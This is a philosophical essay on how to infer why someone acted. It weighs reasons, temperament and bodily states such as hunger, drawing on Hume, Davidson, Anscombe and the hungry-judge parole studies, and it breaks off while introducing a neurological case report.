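# Inferring why someone acted: reasons, temperament, bodily causes and the limits of the evidence

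## One action and its possible causes

An explanation of why someone acted may cite their reasons, their character, the state of their body or their circumstances. Often several of these could explain the same action, and it is then hard to tell which of them produced it and how much each contributed.

Suppose a manager refuses an employee's request for a week's leave. She tells him that the team is short-staffed, which is true, since two of its eight members are away that week and the rota has gaps. She is also severe, as anyone who has worked for her will confirm. When she refuses, it is three in the afternoon and she has not eaten.

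An observer could check every one of these facts and still not know why she refused. Perhaps she refused because she saw the gaps in the rota. Perhaps she turns down most requests, and the gaps gave her an excuse. Perhaps she was hungry and would have agreed after lunch. Perhaps the shortage made her hesitate, and her temper then led her to refuse. The rota, her temper and the missed lunch are the same in each explanation. Learning another fact of the same sort, such as that she had slept badly, wouldn't help, because it would only add another possible cause.

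### Hume's peevish answer

David Hume discusses a very similar case in *Of Liberty and Necessity*, section VIII of his first *Enquiry* (1748). A man of obliging disposition gives a peevish answer because he has toothache or "has not dined". Hume uses the case to support his view that actions follow from motives, characters and circumstances as regularly as physical effects follow from their causes, and that by "necessity" nobody can mean more than this regularity and the inferences people draw from it. He argues that odd behaviour is no counterexample, because it may have a hidden cause, such as the toothache, just as a clock may stop because of a grain of dust. A peasant can say only that the clock does not usually go right, while a clockmaker knows that the spring pushes as it always did, and looks for the dust.

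Hume's obliging man is easier to explain than the manager because peevishness is out of character for him. Something other than his temperament must account for it, and there are few rival explanations to a toothache. The manager's severity, her hunger and the reason she gives could each explain her refusal. Even in the easier case, though, Hume offers two possible bodily causes, a toothache or a missed meal, and does not say how to choose between them if the man had both.

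The man's toothache explains the tone of his answer, but not why he answered at all or what he said. Similarly, hunger might explain why the manager was curt, and the rota why she said no. Two colleagues could argue for some time about "why she did it" before noticing that they were explaining different features of one event.

In a note to the same section, Hume writes that a spectator can commonly infer our actions from our motives and character. Where the spectator cannot, he supposes that he could if he knew every circumstance of our situation and temper, and the "most secret springs" of our disposition. A spectator in the manager's office who knows about the rota, the temper and the missed lunch, but not the secret springs, can correctly predict a refusal without knowing which of the three caused it, since each makes a refusal more likely. It would help to know how she behaves under every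 combination of the three, but hardly anyone knows that much about a colleague. Hume himself allows that some actions cannot be accounted for "either by the person himself or by others".

### Reasons that justify and reasons that explain

Inferring why someone acted is difficult partly because the word "reason" has two meanings. Francis Hutcheson (1728), in *An Essay on the Nature and Conduct of the Passions and Affections*, observed that when we ask for the reason of an action, we sometimes want the truth that moved the agent to do it and sometimes the truth that makes us approve of it. He called the first exciting reasons and the second justifying reasons. A man who loves luxury has an exciting reason to pursue wealth, because wealth buys pleasures. A justifying reason for risking one's life in a just war is that it tends to preserve one's countrymen. In Hutcheson's view, the two kinds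 of reason can differ because people often do what they do not approve of and leave undone things they approve of.

Philosophers now distinguish normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. This distinction does not exactly match Hutcheson's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in favour of it and may also be her reason for introducing it. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. Reducing child obesity would be just as good a reason for the tax, but it would play no part in why she acted.

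Some facts explain an action without counting in favour of it and without being the agent's reason for it. In Shakespeare's play, Othello kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she has been unfaithful. Nothing counts in favour of killing her. He acts on her supposed infidelity, but since she was faithful, many philosophers would say that the killing is explained by the fact that he believed she wasn't. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that his jealousy also explains the killing. Jealousy is not his reason, though, because when he deliberates he thinks about what he believes Desdemona has done, not about how jealous he is.

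The shortage in the manager's team may therefore justify her refusal whether or not she considered it. A personnel officer who reviews the decision and finds gaps throughout the rota learns that the refusal was defensible, which is often all the officer needs to know, but learns much less about why she refused. Hunger, by contrast, can explain a refusal but is a poor justification for one. If she misread the rota and the team had enough people, the supposed shortage could still have been her reason for refusing, but it would not have justified the refusal.

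### Naming the parts of the case

A *motivating reason* is the consideration the agent acted on. If the manager acted on the shortage, her motivating reason is that the team is short-staffed in the week he asked for and that his absence would make matters worse. What people cite as one reason, such as the shortage, is usually a combination of several. A *stated reason* is the reason the agent gives. Even an honest agent may state a reason that differs from the motivating one, since people can be wrong about why they acted.

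A *motive* is the want or concern that moves an agent to act, whether or not she admits to it. The manager might care about getting the work out on time, want to look firm in front of her own director, or hold a grudge against the employee. Hutcheson connected motives to motivating reasons by arguing that every "exciting reason" presupposes some affection. The truth that wealth buys pleasures, for example, will not move a person who does not want pleasures. Likewise, gaps in a rota can move a manager only if she cares about something they threaten. That could be her remaining staff or her annual bonus, so the same consideration can move her through different motives.

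This definition of motive takes a side in a dispute. Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), held that motive is a wider notion than intention and that a motive is not a cause. She distinguished backward-looking motives, such as revenge ("because he killed my brother"), from what she called motive-in-general or interpretative motive, such as friendship. Guver's *The Unity of Motive* (2024) describes a different dispute in law, between those who treat intentions as conscious and purposeful but motives as causal and noncognitive, and those who treat motives as a kind of intention.

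Anyone who asks which motive produced the refusal is assuming that motives are causes, which Anscombe denied. She may still be right that some talk of motives only places an act in a familiar pattern. "She did it out of severity" can mean just that the refusal was typical of her, with no claim about what caused it. Anscombe also conceded that the line between a mental cause and a reason is not always sharp, as in "I put it down because he told me to".

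*Temperament* is a lasting disposition to feel and act in certain ways across many situations. Psychologists often also require a biological basis, but here the manager's severity counts as temperament wherever she got it. A *bodily state* is a physical condition of the agent, such as hunger, pain, a drug effect or a brain lesion. The manager is severe every day, whereas her hunger comes and goes within an afternoon. Either can affect what she does, whether or not it enters her deliberation. If she thinks "I am too hungry to deal with this" and says no in order to get to the canteen, she is treating her hunger as a consideration, which makes it a motivating reason.

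A *candidate cause* is a factor that was present and could have produced the action, and an *operative cause* is a candidate that helped produce it. Either can be a reason, a motive, a temperament or a bodily state. Some philosophers call a motivating reason an "operative reason". "Operative cause" is a broader term, because the manager's hunger could be an operative cause without being her reason for anything.

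### Present, operative, and how much

An inquiry into the refusal has three questions to put about each candidate. Was it present? Did it operate? How much did it contribute?

The first question is fairly simple for hunger and temper, but more complicated for a reason, because a consideration can move someone only if she believes it. If the two absences came up that morning and nobody told her, the team was short-staffed but the shortage was not her reason. If she believed in a shortage that did not exist, an observer who checked only the rota would wrongly rule it out as her reason. So the observer has to establish what she believed as well as the state of the team.

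Suppose the observer finds that the shortage was real, that the manager knew of it, and that she was both severe and hungry. All this could be true of two different managers. The first reads the request, opens the rota, sees the gaps and refuses. The second sees whose name is on the request, decides against him, and then opens the rota to find something to tell him. They give the same answer in the same words. The second manager knew of the shortage, and it would have justified the refusal, but it played no part in her decision. It affected only what she told him, since without the gaps she would have needed a different excuse. Donald Davidson made the general point in 1963 that a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, yet not perform it for that reason. Speaks (2004) quotes the passage in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*.

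Suppose the observer learns that the shortage and the hunger both contributed to her refusal. The gaps may have almost decided the matter, with hunger making her slightly less willing to look for cover. Or she may have hardly minded the gaps, which on most days she would have found someone to fill, and refused mainly because she was hungry and wanted the conversation over. "It was partly the rota and partly that she hadn't eaten" is true in both cases, but the employee would want to know which he is in when deciding whether to ask again tomorrow. Her hunger may also have made the gaps look worse to her than they were, and so affected the decision through the reason. It is not obvious what it would mean to assign each of them a share of that effect.

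A cause that contributed to an action must have operated, and to operate it must have been present. But a cause can be present without operating, or operate without contributing. A negative finding is therefore more useful than a positive one, because it rules the cause out. If the manager had eaten a large lunch at one o'clock, for example, hunger could not explain her refusal. Finding that a cause was present shows only that it may have contributed. This is easy to forget, because discovering that she had not eaten feels like discovering why she said no.

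### The kinds of evidence

An observer has five kinds of evidence to draw on:

- Conduct is the act itself and the manner of it, including what Hume calls "expressions, and even gestures": how quickly she refused, in what tone, and whether she opened the rota first.
- Circumstances are the conditions in which she acted, such as the gaps in the rota, the hour of the day and the lunch still in the office fridge.
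- Past conduct is what she did with earlier requests, on full weeks and thin ones, and it is from behaviour over time, in Hume's account, that we learn the dispositions of the people we know.
- Testimony is what she says about why she refused, to the employee or to someone else later, together with what other people report about her.
- Experiment, in a stricter sense than Hume's (he called the records of wars and revolutions "collections of experiments"), means changing one candidate cause while holding the others fixed and seeing whether the action changes, as if one could put the same request to the same manager on the same afternoon, with the same gaps in the rota, after she had eaten.

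## Having a reason and acting for that reason

Suppose the employee's request was late as well as badly timed. The firm requires four weeks' notice of leave, and he gave ten days. The manager now has two good reasons to refuse, the staff shortage that week and the late notice. She knows and cares about both, but she may have refused for only one of them. If she refused because of the shortage, he could find someone to cover for him and ask again, but finding cover would not help if she refused because of the late notice.

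Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that the reason a person acted on is the one that caused her to act, a view called causalism. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many of his contemporaries thought that reasons could not cause anything, so in their view even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not give a cause of his kneeling. Davidson did more than anyone to reverse that consensus, and most philosophers of action now accept some form of causalism.

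### Davidson's argument

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the first essay in his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Davidson says that someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that her action is of that kind. He calls this pair a primary reason. Pro attitudes include desires, moral views, tastes and passing whims, and a person can have one without ever thinking the action worthwhile. For example, a man might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint. The manager has two primary reasons for refusing. She wants the work covered and believes that refusing will keep it covered. She also wants people to respect the notice rule and believes that refusing will uphold it.

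A primary reason explains an action only under some descriptions. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. He counts this as one action with several descriptions. Wanting light is his reason for flipping the switch, but he has no reason for alerting the prowler. Likewise, the manager's refusal might make the employee miss a wedding she didn't know about. The gaps in the rota may be her reason for refusing leave, but not for keeping him from the wedding.

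Davidson then distinguishes having a reason for an action from acting for that reason. A man may want to lose weight and think that exercise will help, yet exercise only to please his doctor. His wish to lose weight explains his exercising only if he exercised *because* he had that wish. Davidson asks what this "because" means.

His opponents answered that a reason explains an action by redescribing it and placing it in a familiar pattern. Davidson agrees that reasons do this, but thinks it leaves the "because" unexplained. He takes an example from the philosopher A. I. Melden, in which a driver raises his arm to signal. The driver is coming to a turn, knows he should signal, and knows that raising his arm is the way to do it. This shows that he had a reason to raise his arm, but not that he raised it for that reason, since he might have been waving to a friend. Cause and effect is one pattern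 that explains why things happen, and Davidson challenges anyone who has a different pattern in mind to identify it. Failing that, he concludes that the primary reason for an action is its cause.

The argument therefore depends on the lack of a good alternative, as Speaks points out. It may also explain less than it seems to. Jason Dickenson's dissertation, *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* (2004), argues that causalists cannot explain why someone acts on one reason *rather than another* unless they add that one reason had more motivational strength. Their opponents can add this too. Davidson later held that the reason with the most causal force need not be the one the agent thinks best, so the manager might consider the notice rule the better ground for refusing and still refuse because of the gaps.

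Even if Davidson is right, he gives an observer no rule for telling which reason caused the action. Some critics objected that causes require laws, and that no law connects reasons with actions, since two people who receive the same threat may react differently. Davidson replied that we can know that a rock broke a window without knowing any law about which blows break which windows. He thought some law must cover a reason and the action it causes, but that law may describe them in neurological or physical terms. He did not expect precise laws about reasons themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* quotes his example of a man who wants an acorn omelette. The man will generally eat one if he can and no other desire overrides this one, but nobody can say in advance whether another desire will. Similarly, an observer has no law for working out whether two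 absences in a team of eight matter more to this manager than eighteen days of missing notice.

### The climber who lets go

Davidson later described a case that shows why causation by a reason is not enough. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This thought unnerves him so much that his hand loosens. He did not choose to let go, and he did not do so intentionally.

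The climber has a pro attitude and a matching belief, and together they cause the very movement they give him a reason to make, but he does not let go *for* that reason. Philosophers call such a route from a reason to a movement a deviant causal chain. Davidson had once hoped to state sufficient conditions for acting intentionally. After considering the climber, he wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action if they are to be the agent's reasons for it.

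Speaks describes two replies. The modest one is that the reason must cause the action "in the right way", with scientists left to discover what that way is. He asks whether this leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as his opponents'. The more ambitious reply distinguishes between what people do directly, such as opening a hand, and what they do by means of it, such as dropping a companion. When someone does a thing directly, the reason must keep guiding the movement as it happens. The climber's wish sets off the loosening of his hand but does not guide it. When someone does a thing by means of something else, the result must come about according to her plan.

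The manager could be in a similar position. Suppose seeing the gaps in the rota puts her in such a bad mood that she refuses the next request, which happens to be for the week's leave. She would also have refused a request for a new chair. The shortage is a good reason to refuse the leave, she knows about it, and it caused her refusal, but it was not her reason. Her case is harder for an observer than the climber's because she refused deliberately. An observer who could replay the afternoon with a full rota would see her agree to the leave, and might wrongly conclude that she had refused in order to keep the work covered.

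### Anscombe's alternative

Anscombe thought the search for the right kind of causal chain was hopeless. In a later paper, she wrote that whatever causal connection anyone found, we could still ask whether the agent acted for the sake of the end. Singh's *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons* reconstructs her alternative.

She begins with the question "Why?" in a special sense, as a request for the agent's reason. An action is intentional if this question applies to it. The question doesn't apply if the agent didn't know what they were doing, as when Singh imagines spraying his lawn with grass killer that he mistakes for weed killer. It also doesn't apply to involuntary movements, such as the body's jerk on falling asleep, or when the only answer gives a mere cause or a piece of evidence. It still applies when the answer is "no particular reason", just as the question of how much money I have in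 my pocket applies when the answer is "none".

For Anscombe, giving a reason for an action means explaining why it made sense to the agent, not reporting an earlier event that set it off. In her best-known example, a man moves his arm to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water supply, and fills it to poison the people inside. These purposes structure his action, and they do so because he understands what he is doing in this way. On Singh's reading, the man's understanding is only what Aristotle called a *formal* cause, which makes a thing what it is, and not an *efficient* cause, which brings it about. Since the reason is part of the action, there is no causal chain between the two that could go wrong. But Singh notes another philosopher's argument that views like Anscombe's face a parallel problem of deviant *formal* causation.

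On this view, the shortage was the manager's reason if she understood her refusal as keeping the work covered. If she understood it as enforcing the rule, her reason was the late notice. If she understood it as both, she acted for both reasons. Her own answer to "Why?" is then the best evidence, although she could lie.

Anscombe seems unable to allow that the manager could be sincerely mistaken about her reason. Davidson thought that people could make such mistakes. You might believe that you poisoned Charles to save him pain, when you actually did it to get him out of the way. Suppose the manager decided to refuse when she saw the employee's name, but by the time she says no, she sincerely believes that she is protecting the rota. Anscombe would apparently have to say that the shortage was the manager's reason and that her dislike of him was at most a mental cause. Most people would say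 that the manager had deceived herself, and this counts against Anscombe's view.

### Reasons as considerations

Davidson's primary reasons are states of mind, but people who deliberate seldom think about their own states of mind. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, gives the example of Erin, who leaves a room because she thinks a meeting is over. Her reason for leaving is that the meeting is over, which is a claim about the meeting, not her beliefs. If she is wrong, her belief explains why she left, as with Othello. Hieronymi wants an account that connects what explains an action with what the agent counted in its favour.

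She proposes that reasons are considerations that bear on a question. To act for a reason is to take certain considerations to settle the question of whether to act, thereby form an intention, and carry it out. This explains why the climber did not let go for a reason. The weight and danger bore on the question of whether to let go, but his hand loosened before he could settle it.

On Hieronymi's proposal, the shortage was the manager's reason if it settled for her whether to refuse. She may have noticed that the request came late, and even thought this a fair objection, without using it to decide. An observer would therefore want to know whether she opened the rota before or after she made up her mind, and whether she checked the date of the request. If she never looked at the date and nobody told her about it, she can hardly have refused because of it. Hieronymi does not say what it is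 for a consideration to settle a question for someone, and she leaves open whether the relation is causal. She admits that some will see her proposal as an analysis of acting for a reason and not yet an explanation of any action.

Alvarez (2013), in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, separates the claim that explanations of actions by reasons are causal explanations from the claim that reasons are mental states or events that cause actions. Causalists often make both claims together, but she rejects the second. If a gardener waters her plants at dusk because water evaporates quickly in sunshine, her reason is a fact about water. She must know this fact, and we can explain the watering by "her knowing it". But Alvarez argues that this phrase refers to the *fact* that she knows it, and facts are not mental states.

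Someone who agrees with Alvarez about this can still hold that the "because" in "she refused because the team was short-staffed" is causal, a question Alvarez leaves open. For an observer, it makes little difference whether the manager's reason was her state of mind or the state of the rota. If the "because" is causal, the observer has to find out either way whether she knew of the gaps and whether knowing of them affected what she did. Her record might help. If she usually accepts late requests when the team is full and refuses prompt ones when it is short-staffed, she probably refused this one because of the gaps.

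### Two claims about causation

In *Why are people often rational?*, Capraru distinguishes *basic causalism*, the claim that the reasons people act on cause their actions, from *essential causalism*, which adds that causation is what makes something the reason a person acted on. Someone could accept the first and reject the second by holding that the reason a person acts on always causes the action, but that something else makes it the person's reason for acting.

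Capraru thinks Davidson's challenge has been met. Carl Ginet, for example, holds that the intention accompanying an action picks out the person's reason, whether or not the intention causes the action. On his view, the shortage was the manager's reason if she intended her refusal to keep the work covered. George Wilson and Scott Sehon appeal instead to purpose, which they think cannot be reduced to causation.

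Capraru offers a new argument for basic causalism. People often do what they have reason to do, and we can predict their actions from their reasons much better than by chance. We would expect this if reasons cause actions, but it looks like a huge coincidence if they do not. An opponent might reply that intentions cause actions and that people form their intentions in the light of their reasons. But then why do the intentions fit the reasons? The obvious answer is that the reasons cause them. Capraru extends the argument to essential causalism. Anyone who thinks that something other than causation determines which reason the agent acted for has to explain why that other factor is always present where causation is.

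Capraru presents this as shifting the burden of proof, not as a refutation, which seems right. It is a good argument that reasons often cause actions, but it provides little evidence about any particular action. Managers tend to refuse leave when they are short-staffed, and also when people ask late. Both tendencies could be real even if only one of the two reasons had any effect on this occasion.

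If basic causalism is true, an observer who finds that the late notice did not influence the manager can conclude that it was not her reason, whether or not essential causalism is also true. But finding that the shortage did influence her does not show that it was her reason, because it may have influenced her only by spoiling her mood.

### Reasons that fit but do nothing

Julia Tanney and Giuseppina D'Oro have defended a view that would give fit far more weight. They hold that explaining an action by a reason means making sense of it, and on Capraru's reading, the reason that explains an action is the one that makes the most sense of it. On this view, if the shortage were a much better ground for refusing than the late notice, it would be the manager's reason. Capraru objects that this makes people out to be more rational than they are, since they often act for a poor reason when they have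 a better one. The manager might enforce the notice rule out of pettiness and hardly think about the rota.

A reason is idle when the agent has it and it fits what she does, but it plays no part in why she does it. Idle reasons are not rare, since anyone looking for an excuse will choose one that fits. The manager's stated reason would be likely to fit well whether it was her real reason or an excuse, so a good fit is very weak evidence that it was her real one. Checking for fit can still rule out some reasons, because she cannot have refused for a reason that she did not know about or did not care about, but it rules out neither the shortage nor the late notice.

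To choose between the two reasons, the observer needs evidence that would differ depending on which one she acted on. If a reason guided her refusal, as the more ambitious reply to the climber case requires, its influence may show in the details of what she did. Suppose she offers him the following week, when her two absent colleagues will be back. That week also falls within the notice period, so she is willing to waive the rule, and she probably didn't refuse because of the late notice. If she instead tells him to apply for any date at least four weeks away and does not check who will be in, she probably didn't refuse because of the shortage. Neither response is conclusive. For example, she might have refused because of the late notice and offered him the following week only when she saw how disappointed he was.

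## Bodily states as causes of action

The manager could weigh the shortage and the late notice when she decided. She may not have thought about her hunger, yet she might have agreed if she had eaten. If so, her hunger helps to explain the refusal, and it is unclear how much her reason explains.

### Socrates in prison

Plato's *Phaedo* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1914) contains an early discussion of this problem. Socrates, in prison awaiting execution, tells his friends about reading Anaxagoras, a philosopher who held that mind causes all things. Socrates had hoped to learn why it was best for each thing to be as it is, but Anaxagoras explained things by air, ether and water. Socrates compares this to saying that he does everything with intelligence, and then explaining that he is sitting in prison because of the joints in his bones and the sinews that bend his legs. The real causes, he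 says, are that the Athenians thought it best to condemn him and that he thought it right to stay and accept the penalty. If he had not thought so, he says, his bones and sinews would have been in Megara or Boeotia long ago.

Socrates agrees that he could not do what he thinks right without bones and sinews, but he calls it careless to say that he acts because of them. He distinguishes a cause from a condition without which it could not be a cause. The same bones and sinews would have carried him to Megara just as well, so they cannot explain why he stayed in Athens. His opinion of what was best can explain it, because he would have left if he had held a different opinion.

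The sinews were as necessary as the opinion, since Socrates would not be sitting there if he lacked either, and many philosophers would now count both as causes. Which one is worth mentioning depends on what the questioner finds puzzling. If a friend wonders why Socrates is in prison and not in Megara, the answer is Socrates' opinion. If Socrates had been paralysed the day before and the friend were surprised to see him sitting up, the answer would be his sinews.

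The argument also covers only bodily states that would have served either choice equally well. The manager needs her tongue to say yes as much as to say no. But her hunger may make a refusal more likely, so the argument may not cover it.

### Four relations between a bodily state and a reason

Hunger could be a *rival cause* of the refusal. If it would have made the manager refuse almost any request, the shortage does not explain her decision. If hunger and the shortage each made her more likely to refuse, her reason is only part of the explanation.

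A bodily state can instead be an *enabling condition*, like Socrates' sinews. Suppose the manager woke with a migraine and a tablet cleared it by noon. Without the tablet she would have been at home in bed and refused nobody. But she would also have needed the tablet to agree, so the shortage explains her refusal as fully as it would have if she had never had the migraine.

Hunger could also be why the reason appealed to her, if it made the gaps in the rota look like a crisis and the request look unreasonable. The shortage would still be her motivating reason, and she would be honest in citing it. But it would only partly explain what she did, because the rota doesn't explain why she gave the gaps so much weight.

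A reason can be good even when a bodily state is what makes it appealing. Hunger makes a sandwich attractive, and a hungry person has a good reason to eat one. Toothache makes a visit to the dentist seem urgent, and often it is. In these cases the bodily state is relevant to the decision. But the manager's hunger is irrelevant to whether her team can spare another colleague, so if it changed her view of the rota, it distorted that view.

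Finally, a bodily state can be the *physical realisation* of the reason. Most philosophers of mind think that when the manager notices the gaps and worries about them, her noticing and worrying consist in brain activity or depend on it. A scan that detected this activity would show how her brain realised the thought, not that some other cause had replaced it, so the reason would still explain her action.

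An observer who learned that the manager would have agreed after lunch could not tell whether hunger was a rival to her reason or made that reason more appealing, because she would have agreed after lunch in either case. The observer could test this by seeing what she does when she is hungry and the rota is full. If hunger is a rival cause, she will probably still refuse. If hunger makes gaps in the rota look worse, she will probably agree, because there are no gaps. This test could mislead, since a hungry manager who finds no gaps might take the notice rule more seriously and refuse because of that.

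### The exclusion problem

It may seem too easy to say that a reason keeps its credit when a brain state realises it. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued against this in several works, including *Mind in a Physical World* (1998). His argument, the exclusion problem, runs roughly as follows:

1. The movements of the manager's mouth have a physical cause, the activity of her brain and nerves, which is enough to produce them.
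2. Her recognition of the shortage is distinct from this activity, even if it depends on it. Many philosophers accept this because a somewhat different brain could have the same thought.
3. An effect with one sufficient cause does not also have a second, distinct one, except in rare cases such as two gunmen hitting the same victim at the same moment. Human actions are not all like that.
4. Her recognition of the shortage therefore does not cause her mouth to move.

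If this is right, reasons never cause actions, even in people who aren't hungry. Davidson would reject the second step. He held that the mental event *is* a physical event under another description, so there is only one cause. Kim replied that the problem remains, because the event might cause the refusal purely through its electrical and chemical properties. It would then make no difference that the event was also a thought about the rota.

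The main reply rejects the third step, at least for a state and its physical realisation. In *Mental Causation* (1992), Stephen Yablo describes a pigeon trained to peck at red things and nothing else. The pigeon pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck, but it would be absurd to conclude that its being red did nothing. Being scarlet is one way of being red, so both can be causes of the peck. If anything, redness is the better explanation, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle. Likewise, the manager would still have refused if a slightly different pattern of neurons had carried the same thought about the rota.

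The comparison is imperfect, because anyone who understands the word "scarlet" knows that scarlet things are red, whereas nobody could work out from a description of neurons alone that they amounted to a worry about staffing. Kim's defenders can say that this gap is what needs explaining. Still, the pigeon example shows that a sufficient cause at one level of detail does not automatically rule out a less detailed cause.

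The exclusion problem does not help an observer decide why the manager refused, since it applies equally whether she refused because of the gaps or looked for gaps after she had decided. Brain activity caused the refusal in either case, and the observer wants to know which thoughts that activity involved.

### Cornaro's diet

A bodily cause is especially easy to miss when the agent has a principle that recommends the same behaviour. In *The Four Great Errors*, a chapter of *Twilight of the Idols*, Friedrich Nietzsche (1889) discusses Luigi Cornaro, a Venetian whose popular book recommended his very sparse diet as the way to a long and happy life. Cornaro thought that he ate little because he had chosen a wise rule, and that he lived long because he ate little. Nietzsche thought that an unusually slow metabolism caused both Cornaro's small appetite and his long life. He argued that Cornaro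 was not free to eat more, because more food would have made him ill, and that a scholar with a fast metabolism would ruin himself on the same diet.

If Nietzsche is right, Cornaro was wrong both about what the diet did for him and about why he kept to it. His constitution would have made him eat sparingly even without the rule, and the rule seemed wise to him because it suited his constitution. His readers had no way to see this, since a man who follows a strict rule and a man who cannot digest a large dinner eat the same amount.

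Nietzsche offers no evidence about Cornaro's metabolism, and Cornaro's own account supports Nietzsche only in part. Cornaro wrote that he ate and drank freely when he was younger and adopted the diet on his doctors' advice when he was seriously ill. This suggests the rule changed what he ate. But he also wrote that when his family persuaded him to eat slightly more in old age, he soon fell ill, much as Nietzsche would expect. He may have chosen to start the diet but stayed on it because of his constitution.

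Nietzsche draws a much broader conclusion, calling a motive "merely a ripple on the surface of consciousness" that is more likely to hide the causes of an action than to reveal them. He suggests that when people feel well or ill, they want a reason for the feeling, and memory supplies one that has seemed to fit before. A hungry manager might feel irritable, look for a reason, and blame the request on her desk. An experiment with placebo pills and electric shocks gives some support to the idea that people misjudge the source of their bodily feelings. But it does not follow that motives never cause anything. Cornaro's example shows at most that one man misunderstood one habit, and we could discover such a mistake only by finding that his behaviour followed his constitution more closely than his rule.

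### Parole judges and their meals

In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) tried to find out whether something like the manager's hunger affects real decisions. They studied 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges on 50 days over ten months. Most were on requests for parole, and the rest were on other requests, such as to have a tracking device removed or to move to another prison. A judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, spending about six minutes on each, and stopped for a late-morning snack and for lunch, which divided the day into three sessions.

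The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end. After a meal, the rate returned to about 65%. The pattern remained when Danziger and colleagues accounted for the seriousness of the crime, the time served, previous imprisonments and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation programme to go to. The judges and other parole board members they surveyed were unaware of the pattern.

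Danziger and colleagues did not claim to have shown that hunger was responsible for this pattern, although people often call it the "hungry judge" effect. They suspected that judges tire after making many decisions and fall back on the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is. Every break involved both food and rest, so the study could not separate their effects, and nobody measured the judges' mood or tiredness. When the analysis included both the minutes since the session began and the number of cases heard, only the number of cases predicted the rulings. This counts slightly against hunger, which should depend on the minutes, but the evidence is weak because the two measures rose together so closely.

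The comparison is only fair if the cases at the end of a session were as strong as those at the beginning. *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, 2011) concluded that the order was not random, based on the data, records of another 227 decisions, and interviews with lawyers, a parole judge and others. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) explains that boards tried to finish the cases from one prison before a break, and usually left those without a lawyer until last. Prisoners without a lawyer made up about a third of the cases and won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one. A lawyer with several clients might also have presented the strongest case first.

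This could explain part of the decline. But if lawyers were the only difference, the success rate could fall only from 35% to 15%, much less than the reported fall from 65% to almost nothing. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation. Chatziathanasiou points out that they did not say whether it became smaller.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, gave another explanation that does not depend on hunger or tiredness. Favourable rulings took longer on average, 7.4 minutes compared with 5.2, so a judge who wants to stop for lunch on time will tend to put off the longer cases, which succeed more often. Glöckner simulated a judge who decides every case on its merits but does not start one that would overrun the session. With five minutes left, 12% of the favourable cases would still fit, compared with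 46% of the unfavourable ones. Since 36% of all cases were favourable, only about one in eight of the cases short enough to start would succeed. The postponed cases open the next session and raise its early success rate. The simulated success rate fell about as steeply as the real one.

This simulation requires the judge to guess how long a case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say that the judges knew nothing about a case until it came before them. Glöckner thinks a thick file might be enough of a clue. He also found that even without any such guess, leaving out the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original study did, could produce a decline of about 15%, provided each ruling was slightly correlated with the one before. His explanation for the whole pattern therefore depends on planning that nobody has directly observed, since the effect he found without planning accounts for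 only a small part of it.

Chatziathanasiou also argues from the size of the effect. A fall from 65% to 5% is a difference of almost two standard deviations, whereas a joint study by 23 laboratories found practically no effect of mental depletion. He quotes the psychologist Daniel Lakens, who joked that if hunger affected people this strongly, society would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45. The size of the fall makes it unlikely that tiredness or hunger caused all of it, but doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Chatziathanasiou goes too far in concluding that there is no hungry judge effect, since finding another possible explanation for the decline doesn't show that the first one is false.

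A newer analysis suggests that something remains to be explained. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) found a similar but weaker pattern in Israeli parole decisions from 2005 to 2008. They report that neither having a lawyer nor the lawyer's experience accounts for it. They also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that planning the length of sessions was the main cause. They too leave open whether hunger, bad mood or tiredness from making choices is responsible. Two of the four researchers worked on the original study, and this is a discussion paper, so an independent check would be valuable.

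*Ramadan fasting increases leniency in judges from Pakistan and India* (Sultan Mehmood, Avner Seror and Daniel Chen, 2023) comes closer to testing hunger itself. It covers roughly half a million cases and 10,000 judges. Observant Muslims do not eat or drink between dawn and sunset during Ramadan, and the length of the fast varies with the season and with how far north the court is. The study found that Muslim judges acquitted more defendants when the fast was longer. Ramadan is also a time of prayer and charity, so its religious meaning, rather than hunger, might explain the leniency. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that hunger generally makes judges harsher.

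Israeli parole judges granted fewer requests late in a session, and probably not only because of the order of the cases. The judges' own condition likely had a much smaller effect than the famous figures suggest, and nobody has shown that hunger caused it. Even a well-established average effect would give only a wide range for the probability that a particular prisoner was refused because of the hour. It also wouldn't show how tiredness affected the decision. A tired judge might refuse without thinking much about the case, or might read the prisoner's record carefully and find it more worrying than he would have at nine in the morning.

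### A tumour that grew back

In *Right Orbitofrontal Tumor With Pedophilia Symptom and Constructional Apraxia Sign* (2003), the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow describe a 40-year-old teacher whom they could follow as his bodily state changed. He had no known history of sexual interest in children when he began to collect child pornography and made sexual advances towards his young stepdaughter. A court convicted him and let him enter a treatment programme instead of prison, but the programme expelled him for propositioning staff and other patients.

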